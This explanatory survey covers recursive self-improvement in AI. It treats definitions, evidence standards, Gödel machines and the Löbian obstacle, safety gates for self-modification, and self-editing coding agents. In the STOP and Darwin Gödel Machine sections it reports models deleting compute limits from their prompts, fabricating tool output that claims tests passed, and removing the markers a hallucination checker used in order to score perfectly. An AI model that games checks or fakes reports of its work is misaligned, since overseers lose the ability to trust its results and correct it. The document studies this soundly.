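# Verifying and measuring recursive self-improvement in AI systems

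## What is recursive self-improvement, and which claims about it can be tested?

Recursive self-improvement occurs when a system retains changes that make it better at producing further improvements. The system may be a single program, a language model with the software around it, or a whole laboratory in which people and machines share the research. For most of its history, the idea was speculation about machines that nobody knew how to build, but that changed quickly. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) collected 173 preprints with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, and 153 of them date from 2026.

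Discussions of recursive self-improvement usually start with an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

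The first step is close to true by definition, since a machine that outdoes every engineer can out-design them. The explosion also requires each generation to gain enough design ability to keep the next gain from shrinking. The philosopher David Chalmers made this premise explicit in 2010 and called it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis is not obviously true. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and then works on its own source code. Its output goes back in as input, as in Good's story, but the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain.

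Later writers have used the phrase to mean different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized it, used it only for changes that expand a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on tasks. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces that usage and also describes the strictest formal version, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the rewrite beneficial. Current usage is looser. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organization that assesses risks from advanced AI, found that some people apply the term to any feedback in which a model's capabilities help build better models. Others use it only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for growth that is fully autonomous. The METR researchers and their co-authors abandoned it as a technical term.

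Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, takes the strong reading, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that no one had reached that point. The essay describes the stages leading to it. Engineers first copied short snippets of code from chatbots, then agents edited whole files, and now agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the final stage, which the essay does not date, agents would build and train the models. Clark has elsewhere called the strong reading the "maximalist" version and contrasted it with a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI laboratories. Both terms appear in the dated quotations collected in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

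Much of the disagreement comes from definitions that require autonomy or speed. If the definition requires only that retained changes help produce later ones, autonomy and speed can be measured separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses this kind of definition, under which the process may run through people, agents, automated tests and computing hardware together and need not involve one AI rewriting itself. A laboratory full of human researchers could therefore qualify, while a fully automated one could fail to if none of its changes made the next change easier to find.

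Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, identifies "self" as the part of the phrase that most needs explaining. Yampolskiy had already noted that a system which replaces most of its code in each generation has no obvious self left to improve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats "self" as purely structural, meaning only that the process acts on itself. Testing such systems seems to require no more than this definition.

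### One round of a loop

Most of the systems now under study are language-model agents. A language model produces text using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To act on anything, it needs a harness, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory around the model. The harness gives the model instructions, lets it run commands, stores what it did earlier, and determines when it tries again or stops. The practitioner's blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes a shorthand from the developers of a harness at the Chinese company DeepSeek: "Agent = Model + Harness". An agent can improve through further training, which changes the model's weights, or through changes to the harness, which may only require editing a text file.

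A hypothetical coding agent receives a bug report and the relevant code, then tries to fix the bug. It succeeds if the repaired code passes a fixed set of tests. Its developers collect 100 bug reports for development work, and the agent fixes 40 of the bugs. The developers then start an improvement loop.

The improver, the part that proposes changes, is the same language model working from separate instructions. It reads the logs of the 60 failures and finds that the agent often declares a repair finished without having run the tests, so it proposes an edit to the harness that blocks the agent from stopping until the tests have run. The loop installs this edit in a copy of the agent and runs the copy on the same 100 reports, and the copy repairs 43. That count is the development signal, the score the loop uses to choose between versions. In this loop, a copy replaces the current agent only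 if it scores higher. Since 43 is more than 40, the edit stays, and the next round begins from the edited agent. After thirty rounds, the agent repairs 55 of the 100.

Loops of this kind exist. The same blog post describes an agent that worked on Kimi K3's harness for 17 hours, at a computing cost of about $50. The number of tasks solved rose from 69 to 79 out of 89 because the new harness handled retries and processes better and detected when the agent was repeating steps without progress. Some months earlier, people had applied much the same method by hand to Claude Opus 4.5 and raised its score from 47% to 57% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

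### Four kinds of change

The field's terms do little to distinguish the things a loop might change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, argues that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-play" hide large differences in ambition and risk. Chen and colleagues distinguish four kinds of change, and the bug-repairing agent can illustrate each.

- **A task-local correction** alters one answer. The agent's repair fails a test, so it reads the error message and rewrites the repair. The next bug report meets exactly the same agent.
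- **A persistent change** alters something the system keeps, so that later tasks go differently. The compulsory test run is an example, and so would be new weights or a note in memory.
- **A structural change** alters the improver. The loop might rewrite the improver's instructions so that it sorts failures by cause before it proposes anything.
- **A criterion change** alters the standard of success. The loop might stop relying on tests and let a model judge, a language model acting as grader, decide whether a repair looks right.

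One edit can be of several kinds at once. If the improver runs inside the same harness as the agent it edits, the compulsory test run changes the improver too. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) says that when coding agents revise their own control code, whether the revision counts as recursive depends on how it affects later updates. The kind of change also doesn't determine whether it is useful. An agent can retain a useless note, and a loop that can rewrite its improver can make the improver worse.

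The criterion for recursion is disputed. The blog post argues that a system must raise its own standard, so that later rounds face a harder test which it still cannot cheat, and that no public system does this. This requirement is reasonable for open-ended improvement, where any fixed test eventually becomes too easy. It seems too strong as a condition on all recursive improvement, because an improver can get better at finding changes while the standard stays the same. A moving standard also makes progress harder to see. If the invented loop replaced its tests with a lenient model judge in round ten, the score would jump even if the loop fixed no more bugs than before.

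### Five claims

A persistent change is easy to demonstrate by comparing the files before and after. Showing that it is an improvement requires an audit, a test of the claimed gain that played no part in choosing the changes. Chen and colleagues ask for independence in two respects. The tasks must be held out, meaning that nobody used them to select changes, checkpoints or settings, and the grader must not share the systematic errors of whatever produced the development signal. New tasks graded by the model judge used during development meet the first requirement but may well fail the second.

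Five distinct claims appear in papers on recursive self-improvement. The first is a product claim, about the final system, and the other four are process claims, about the improvement loop that produces it.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system outperforms the initial one | An audited gain on held-out tasks, with an independent grader and a matched budget |
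| Accumulation | Performance rises over the retained rounds | An audited score for every retained round on one fixed set of tasks |
| Repeatability | The loop yields gains again when it starts afresh | Audits of at least two independent reruns of the full loop, with the variation between them |
| Better improver | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test, which runs both improvers from the same starting system at a matched budget and audits the results |
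| Compounding | The gains from better improvers themselves grow | Repeated swap tests over a stated horizon, with the total cost |

The rise from 40% to 55% does not yet support any of the five claims. The loop kept edits that raised the count on these 100 reports, and some will have done so by luck or because they suited these reports in particular. Suppose the developers test the old and new agents on 200 bug reports that the loop never touched, give both the same number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) for each report, and grade both with tests the agents cannot alter. If the results are again 40% and 55%, and the gap is too wide to be chance, the developers have a better product. The token limits need to match because an agent that uses three times as many tokens on each bug may do better only because it makes more attempts. The result would apply to repairing bugs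 of this sort, not to designing new software.

The audited gain of 15 points does not show whether improvements accumulated over successive edits. The compulsory test run might account for the whole gain, and later edits might have added nothing. The development scores cannot rule this out, because the loop accepts an edit only when the score goes up, so the retained scores rise even if the edits bring no real improvement. Audits after each retained round could distinguish a steady climb from one early jump.

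To test whether the result is repeatable, the developers need to go back to the original agent and run all thirty rounds again. If three such runs ended at 55%, 47% and 41% on the held-out reports, the first result would have owed much to a lucky series of proposals. Testing the finished 55% agent several times would measure only how consistently that agent performs, not how reliably the loop produces agents that good.

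The number doesn't measure whether the improver itself got better, and in this example the improver did not, since its model and instructions stayed the same for all thirty rounds. Fixed improvers are more common than the word "recursive" suggests. They can make the first three claims true, and Chen and colleagues observe that many useful systems work this way. As the blog post acknowledges, the Kimi K3 result also doesn't show that the edited system had become better at finding its next edit.

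If the loop also rewrites the improver's instructions, the final score still doesn't show whether the improver got better, because the improver in round thirty works on a different agent, with different failures, than the improver in round one did. Its gains may shrink because the easy bugs are gone, even while it is getting better at its job. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which concerns robots, distinguishes three questions: whether a system acts better, whether a new procedure teaches better, and whether the improved improver can improve itself. Its proposed test for the second is to start the old and new procedures from a common learner with matched resources.

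It follows that not every claim requires the one before it to be true. A loop may reliably produce a gain by the end of each run without improving at every round. A later improver may also beat an earlier one from the same starting point, even if the run that produced it showed no gain.

Compounding requires the most evidence. One successful swap test would show that the round-thirty improver beats the original. To show compounding, the developers would need a series of such tests in which the advantage keeps growing. They would also need a record of the resources each step used, since a gain may come from more computing rather than a better improver. Good's intelligence explosion is a claim of compounding over many generations of machines. In a survey also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing systems can retain useful changes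 and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that no study has yet established reliably accelerating improvement.

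## Can a system prove that a change to itself is an improvement?

Audits and swap tests run a changed system and measure the results. A proof could establish that a change is an improvement before the system makes it, and would also cover cases that the tests left out. Mathematical work on such proofs predates language-model agents, and much of it starts from the Gödel machine.

### The Gödel machine

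*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that exchanges inputs and outputs with an environment over a lifetime of discrete time steps. Its utility function defines success, typically as the total reward expected over the rest of its life.

The initial program has two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, which may be a poor one. The other is a proof searcher, which works from a list of axioms:

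- The hardware axioms specify how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- The initial-state axioms describe the starting program, including the proof searcher. This is not circular, since a program can contain instructions for printing itself.
- The environment axioms state whatever the designers know about how the world responds, which may be only a set of possible probability distributions.
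- The reward and utility axioms define the goal and count the cost of computation, including the cost of searching for proofs.

The axioms of logic, arithmetic and probability complete the list. The searcher tries small programs that build proofs line by line and write a candidate replacement for the current software. These programs can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording an observed part of the machine's memory, so an invalid step can't enter the proof. The machine runs the candidate only after proving what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem, which states that switching to the candidate at a given moment yields higher utility than keeping the current software.

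Some target theorems should be easy to prove, for example when the candidate doubles the speed of one subroutine in the proof searcher and takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime to install. The proof only has to show which option has the higher expected utility, without calculating either value.

Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite made in this way is globally optimal in a particular sense. If the machine keeps its current software, it continues to search and might later find a better rewrite. A proof that switching now beats waiting therefore covers those later candidates too. The machine can't get stuck by accepting a small gain that rules out a larger one, unless the small gain is worth more by its own utility function. But the result holds only relative to the axioms and the utility function. If the axioms about the environment are false, the machine may correctly derive from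 them that a harmful rewrite is optimal.

The target theorem also doesn't distinguish between a system getting better at solving problems and getting better at improving itself. It concerns total future utility, so either a rewrite of the problem solver alone or a faster proof searcher can satisfy it.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, partly because its proof search would need so much computation. The initial searcher gives each proof-building program a share of time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of twenty instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰. Schmidhuber's guarantee that the search is asymptotically optimal excludes this factor, because it stays constant as problems get harder. The machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to reduce the factor, but it would first have to find a proof with the slow searcher.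 The designers would also need axioms about the environment that were true and strong enough to prove which of two programs does better in it. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to pass over some real improvements.

### Trusting a successor

A rewritten system may rewrite itself again in ways the original can't foresee. In *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* illustrates the problem with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they had good reason to believe it would play to win because they understood how it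 searched through possible games. Similarly, an agent that can't list its successor's actions in advance needs a general statement about them, such as "every action it takes will be safe".

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that standard logic makes such statements hard to prove. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a proof system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The agent knows that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe. To conclude that those actions are safe, it also needs the principle that any action T proves safe is safe. Since the agent reasons in T, it has to prove this principle in T.

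Löb's theorem blocks that step. By this theorem, T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only for sentences S that it already proves. If T proves this conditional, then adding the negation of S to T gives a system that can prove that T does not prove S, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so the negation of S contradicts T, and T proves S.

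If T could prove the principle for every action, it would prove every action safe, including harmful ones, and its proofs of safety would be useless. Under this limitation, called the Löbian obstacle, the agent can still approve the successor if it proves for itself that each possible action is safe, but then it gains little from having a more capable successor.

Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine needs no separate proof about later rewrites, because a proof of the target theorem already covers their effects. This is true of any such proof the machine finds, but Löb's theorem gives a reason to doubt that it can find one when the value of a rewrite depends on trusting what the successor will prove.

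The simplest partial solution gives each successor a weaker proof system. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound, so the agent can trust its successor, but the proof systems weaken with every generation and the chain eventually ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered replacing the fixed number of remaining generations with a symbol for an unspecified number. Each agent relies on its successor for one generation fewer, but all can use the same written rules. Other researchers have replaced certainty with probability, which allows a system to be highly confident in its own reasoning without proving it sound.

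Too much trust in its successors can lead an agent to put off a task forever. Suppose an agent must press a button at some point, with no deadline. If it could rely freely on its successor's proofs, it might reason that the successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so waiting is safe. Each successor can reason the same way, so the button is never pressed. A satisfactory solution has to permit trust in successors while ruling out this argument, known as the procrastination paradox.

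A more practical option is to keep the proof checker fixed. New versions can search for proofs in any way, because the same checker examines every proof. The system can no longer improve its standard of proof, and people have to decide whether to trust that standard. This seems a reasonable trade-off for near-term systems.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem applies to properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. People sometimes take this to show that no system could ever verify its own improvements.

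No test can correctly decide, for every program, whether it repairs more bugs than the current version. Suppose such a test existed, and some program B passed it. For any other program P, we could build a program that runs P to the end, discards the result, and then behaves like B. This new program would pass the test if P eventually stops, and fail if P runs forever, because it would never get to repair anything. The test would therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

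The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but not a proof about a particular one. If P prints a word and stops, proving that it stops is trivial. A checker can also return "not proved", and a self-improving system can discard the changes that get this result. Because the system chooses which changes to propose, it can favor those whose effects are easy to prove. Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem concerns functions over infinite domains, whereas a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

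In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes building on this freedom. Programs that can inspect and modify themselves are hard to analyze, because a modification may change what later code means. If every modification must come with a proof, we can establish properties of the whole system even though it keeps changing. But the system must then reject good changes that come without proofs.

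### Gates that classify and gates that verify

Developers can train a classifier to recognize bad changes instead of proving that changes are improvements. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a classifier could work indefinitely as a gate that accepts or rejects each change the system proposes to its parameters. The gate's risk at each step is the probability that it accepts an unsafe change, and its acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires the risks to add up to a finite total over an endless run, and the acceptance rates to add up to infinity. The second requirement rules out a gate that rejects everything, which would meet the first but stop all progress.

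Scrivens often calls the accepted changes improvements, but the definitions require only that they be safe. A change that makes the system slightly worse at its task can therefore count in full.

The main theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, no classifier can meet both conditions. Safe and unsafe changes must overlap in the features that the classifier sees, so that any region containing some of the safe changes also contains some of the unsafe ones. The distributions of safe and unsafe changes must stay the same over time, and a measure of the difference between them, the Rényi divergence, must be finite at a sufficiently high order. The risk at step n must also fall at least as fast as c/nᵖ, where c is a constant and p is greater than 1. The proof uses a standard inequality to show that

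acceptance rate ≤ C × (risk)ᵝ

where C and β depend on how far apart the two distributions are, and β is less than 1. To reduce its risk, the classifier has to become stricter, which makes it reject more safe changes as well. When the risk falls as a power of n, a suitable choice of β makes the acceptance rates add up to a finite number too.

In a simple example, the classifier receives one score for each change, and the scores for safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose centers are one standard deviation apart. For this separation, one valid choice of constants is β = 2/3 and C = e, about 2.72. The risk at step n is 0.1/n².

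| Step | Risk allowed | Ceiling on acceptance rate | Best possible classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 59% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 0.13% | 0.05% |

Over an infinite run, the risks add up to about 0.16 and the ceilings to about 2.1. So even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept no more than about two of them on average.

Real safe and unsafe changes may be harder to tell apart. In Scrivens's companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), the measured separations were between 0.059 and 0.091 standard deviations, and all 18 classifier configurations failed the two conditions. At a separation of 0.09, the best possible classifier with a risk of 0.1% would accept only about 0.14% of safe changes.

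The theorem does not cover risk that falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n). The total risk is still finite in that case, but the best classifier may satisfy both conditions. Scrivens therefore gives a separate limit for finite runs. With a separation of one standard deviation and a total risk of 1 spread over a million steps, the best classifier's acceptance rates add up to about 87. A verifier that accepts half of all safe changes would reach 500,000. For runs of a hundred steps or fewer, Scrivens grants that a classifier may be good enough.

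The proposed verifier starts from parameters known to be safe by some margin. It divides that margin by a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the system's behavior can change for a given change in its parameters. The result is the radius of a ball around the starting parameters, and any change that stays inside the ball is safe. The verifier accepts those changes and rejects the rest, so its risk is zero. If the ball contains a fixed share of the safe proposals, the acceptance rates add up to infinity.

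The contrast between classifying and verifying is less fundamental than Scrivens suggests. The ball test is itself a yes-or-no rule applied to parameters. The theorem doesn't apply to it because the ball contains no unsafe changes, which violates the assumption of overlap. A classifier given the distance from the safe starting point as a feature could apply the same rule, though the proof is needed to know that the ball is safe.

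A system can accept infinitely many changes and still improve only a limited amount, because all of them may lie in the same small ball around its starting point. To move further, it has to verify a new starting point. Scrivens's formal bounds allow only about two training steps in a model the size of Qwen-7B, which has about seven billion parameters.

Scrivens also tested the verifier on GPT-2, a small language model, allowing changes to 147,456 added parameters. All 50 sampled changes inside the ball were safe, and the estimated acceptance rate was 35%. But the guarantee depends on an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, which Scrivens made from random probes with a fivefold safety factor. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value, so a safe change could still leave the model much worse.

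### What machine-checked proofs now cover

Language models have made proofs much easier to find. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a collaboration with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. People don't need to read them all, because a separate program checks them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, since the checker rejects it and the model must try again.

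The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to try to crash it. Claude turned the existing tests into mathematical specifications and proved that they hold for every permitted input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover inputs under 64 MB in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error. Claude also repaired bugs it found and proved the repaired versions correct, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"). One of the bugs, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

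This comes close to a system that makes a change and proves the change is good, and it works because "good" has a precise meaning here. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone must write down how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it, and that designers can't anticipate everything that happens once people start using the application.

For a learned system, that specification is usually missing. Developers could prove that the bug-repairing agent's edited harness never lets it stop before running the tests, because that rule is a property of ordinary code. Whether the edit makes the agent repair more bugs depends on how the language model responds and on which bugs people report in the future, and nobody has axioms for either. The developers can run both versions on a fixed list of reports and count the bugs each one repairs, but extending the result to new reports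 requires a statistical argument.

Proof is possible even for large models, so their size is not the difficulty. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a given reply. In its developers' test on a model with 400 billion parameters, checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The proof would be just as valid if the model's answer were wrong.

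Proof is most useful for testing self-modifications when the improvement reduces to a property of code. If a system rewrites a routine to run faster, proving that the new version gives the same outputs and takes less time is enough to justify the change. For changes meant to make an agent better at open-ended work, developers have had to rely on experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, still rewrites its own code but uses benchmark tests instead of proof.

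## How do agents that rewrite their own code work?

A harness is ordinary software, so a language model that can repair other people's programs can also edit the harness it runs in. Since 2023, researchers have built several systems on this idea. They keep the model's weights fixed and search for a better harness. The systems differ in which parts of the harness can be edited, what proposes the edits, how candidates are scored, and which candidates are kept for further editing.

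### Early systems: STOP and Meta Agent Search

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) applied a program improver to its own code. They wrote a short "seed" improver by hand. It takes a program and a function that scores programs, prompts GPT-4 for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score.

To work on itself, the improver needs a score for improvers. STOP's score, the meta-utility, comes from running an improver on practice tasks and averaging the scores of the programs it returns. If I is the improver, û the meta-utility and L the language model, one round is

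Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The current improver takes its own code as the program to improve, and whatever it returns becomes the next improver. The rule for choosing among candidates is part of that code, so later versions can change the rule too. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used beam search, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, all established methods for searching many possible solutions. When Zelikman and colleagues put limits on computing into the seed improver's prompt, GPT-4 deleted them in later rounds, so the researchers moved the limits into the description of the scoring function.

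In the main experiment, the practice task was to work out a hidden rule about ten-bit strings from examples, some of them mislabeled. Over five runs with GPT-4, the average score on new instances of the task rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement, but it fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. One of the improved improvers also beat the seed on five other tasks, though the margins varied widely. It scored 75% against the seed's 21% on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, but 22.1% against 20.6% on an assignment problem.

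These figures are out of date, since the models are from 2023. Zelikman and colleagues did not consider STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed. They also noted that an improver can do better on other tasks without being better at improving itself.

A year later, *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) introduced Meta Agent Search, in which a fixed "meta agent" designs separate agents to solve tasks. The meta agent reads an archive of earlier designs, describes a new idea, writes it as a function in code, and reviews it twice to make sure it is novel. The system then tests the new agent on validation tasks from the target domain, and the meta agent has up to five attempts to fix any errors. The system adds the new agent and its score to the archive. The new agent never takes over the design work, so this loop can produce better agents but can't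 improve the meta agent.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used one coding agent both to solve coding tasks and to edit its own code. They reasoned that editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing itself.

The starting agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One ran shell commands, and the other could view files or overwrite them, but only whole files at a time. Edits could change the tools, the prompts and the workflow. The loop works as follows:

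1. Test the starting agent on a coding benchmark and store it in an archive with its score.
2. Choose a parent from the archive at random, favoring agents that score well and have few working children.
3. Give a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. This model suggests one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
4. Have the parent implement the request in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
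5. Test the child on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
6. Add the child to the archive with its score, even if it scores below its parent. Discard it only if it doesn't run or can no longer edit code.
7. Return to step 2 until the loop has produced 80 children.

The random choice in step 2 gives each agent a weight of

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the loop is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent.

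On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Polyglot, the other benchmark, has programming exercises in six languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the loop used, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, where most of the tasks were held out.

The successful edits resemble changes a human engineer might make. Edits to the file editor let it show selected lines and replace particular strings. The workflow was also changed so that the agent attempted a task several times and used another model call to choose the best attempt. The final SWE-bench agent descends from two agents that scored below their own parents. A loop that kept only improvements would have discarded those two.

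Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second version copies the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), a similar system from 2025. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), SICA's own score rose from 17% to 53% on a different sample of SWE-bench tasks. The third version copies Meta Agent Search.

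The archive clearly helps, since the version without one made almost no progress. The evidence for letting the improver change is weaker, partly because the runs being compared did not cost the same. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run in which the starting agent made all the edits cost about $10,000. These costs also make repeat runs scarce. On the cheaper Polyglot benchmark, three full runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

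Some of the gains carried over to other benchmarks and models. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice the starting agent's share. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older model, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. However, the agent developed on Polyglot scored only about one percentage point higher than the starting agent when other models ran it.

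The SWE-bench result is complicated by the fact that, in step 3, the model that suggests improvements receives the hidden tests that decide whether an agent has solved a task. It could in principle pass on the answers, for example by suggesting a tool suited to one particular bug. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

Gaming did occur in a separate run, which was meant to stop agents from inventing tool results. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed output as plain text, including a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. To catch this, the harness added markers to the record of each real tool call. A model that imitated such a record would copy the markers too, so a checking function could find them in its text.

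One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two edits. Against its instructions, it had removed the markers the checker looked for, without fixing the underlying problem. Another agent scored 1.67 without gaming the checker, partly by deleting invented tool results from its output. The agents could not see the checking functions in this run. Zhang and colleagues found that gaming was more frequent when agents could see them.

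### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine favors high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that their descendants will also score well. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on completed searches. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's searches, the correlation between an agent's score and the best score among its descendants was only 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot.

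The Huxley-Gödel Machine edits the same kind of coding agent as the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it chooses which agent to edit by the record of the agent's whole clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It calculates the share of tests passed out of all those the clade's members have taken. Suppose agent A passes 5 tests out of 10, and its two children pass 2 out of 10 each. The clade has passed 9 of 30 tests, or 30%. Agent B passes 4 out of 10, but its two children pass 6 and 5 out of 10, so its clade has passed 50%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to edit A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to edit B.

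The choice is still partly random. For each agent, the system draws a plausible success rate based on the clade's record, then edits the agent with the highest draw. This method, Thompson sampling, gives clades with few tests a reasonable chance of being chosen, because their plausible rates cover a wide range. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates making agents from testing them. It runs one test at a time and can go back to testing an older agent whenever that looks more useful, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine runs a whole batch of tests on each new agent, even if it fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine makes a new agent only if the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents.

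The clade's record predicted the best descendant better than an agent's own score did, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot. These correlations are weighted toward agents that were tested more. Without the weighting, the correlation on SWE-bench is 0.51, modestly higher than the 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure.

Wang and colleagues compared three systems with the same starting agent, the same models and 800 tests each. The starting agent solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, and SICA 50.0% before repeated errors stopped it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it used less than half the computing time (517 processor-hours against 1,231), partly because it ran edits and tests in parallel.

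A longer run used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4% with GPT-5 mini. Because those tasks also guided the search, Wang and colleagues tested the resulting agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, where the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model, which is one task fewer. Wang and colleagues describe their agent as human-level in the sense that it performs about as well as a system people designed.

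### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns a failed task into a suggested edit, and the agent can't change that step. The design also depends on the tasks involving coding, because an agent that learned to write better poetry would not become better at editing its own code as a result.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) removed both restrictions by putting two agents into one editable program. The task agent does the assigned task, and the meta agent edits the program and may change any part of it, including its own code. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the results of earlier tests, and the number of rounds left. The archive and the rule for choosing parents come from the Darwin Gödel Machine, and in the main experiments they stay fixed.

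The first meta agent was very simple, and later ones built tools for their own use. One wrote code to record every generation's score and calculate whether scores were trending upward. Another kept notes between rounds. In one run on predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, the meta agent noted that a recent edit had overcorrected, leaving an agent that accepted 94% of the papers. The next edit added specific grounds for rejection.

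Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times for 100 rounds and reported median scores on held-out tasks. In paper review, the agents predicted 71% of decisions correctly, compared with 63% for an earlier reviewing agent designed by people. The starting agent scored zero only because it did not give its answers in the required format, so some of the gain came from learning to use that format.

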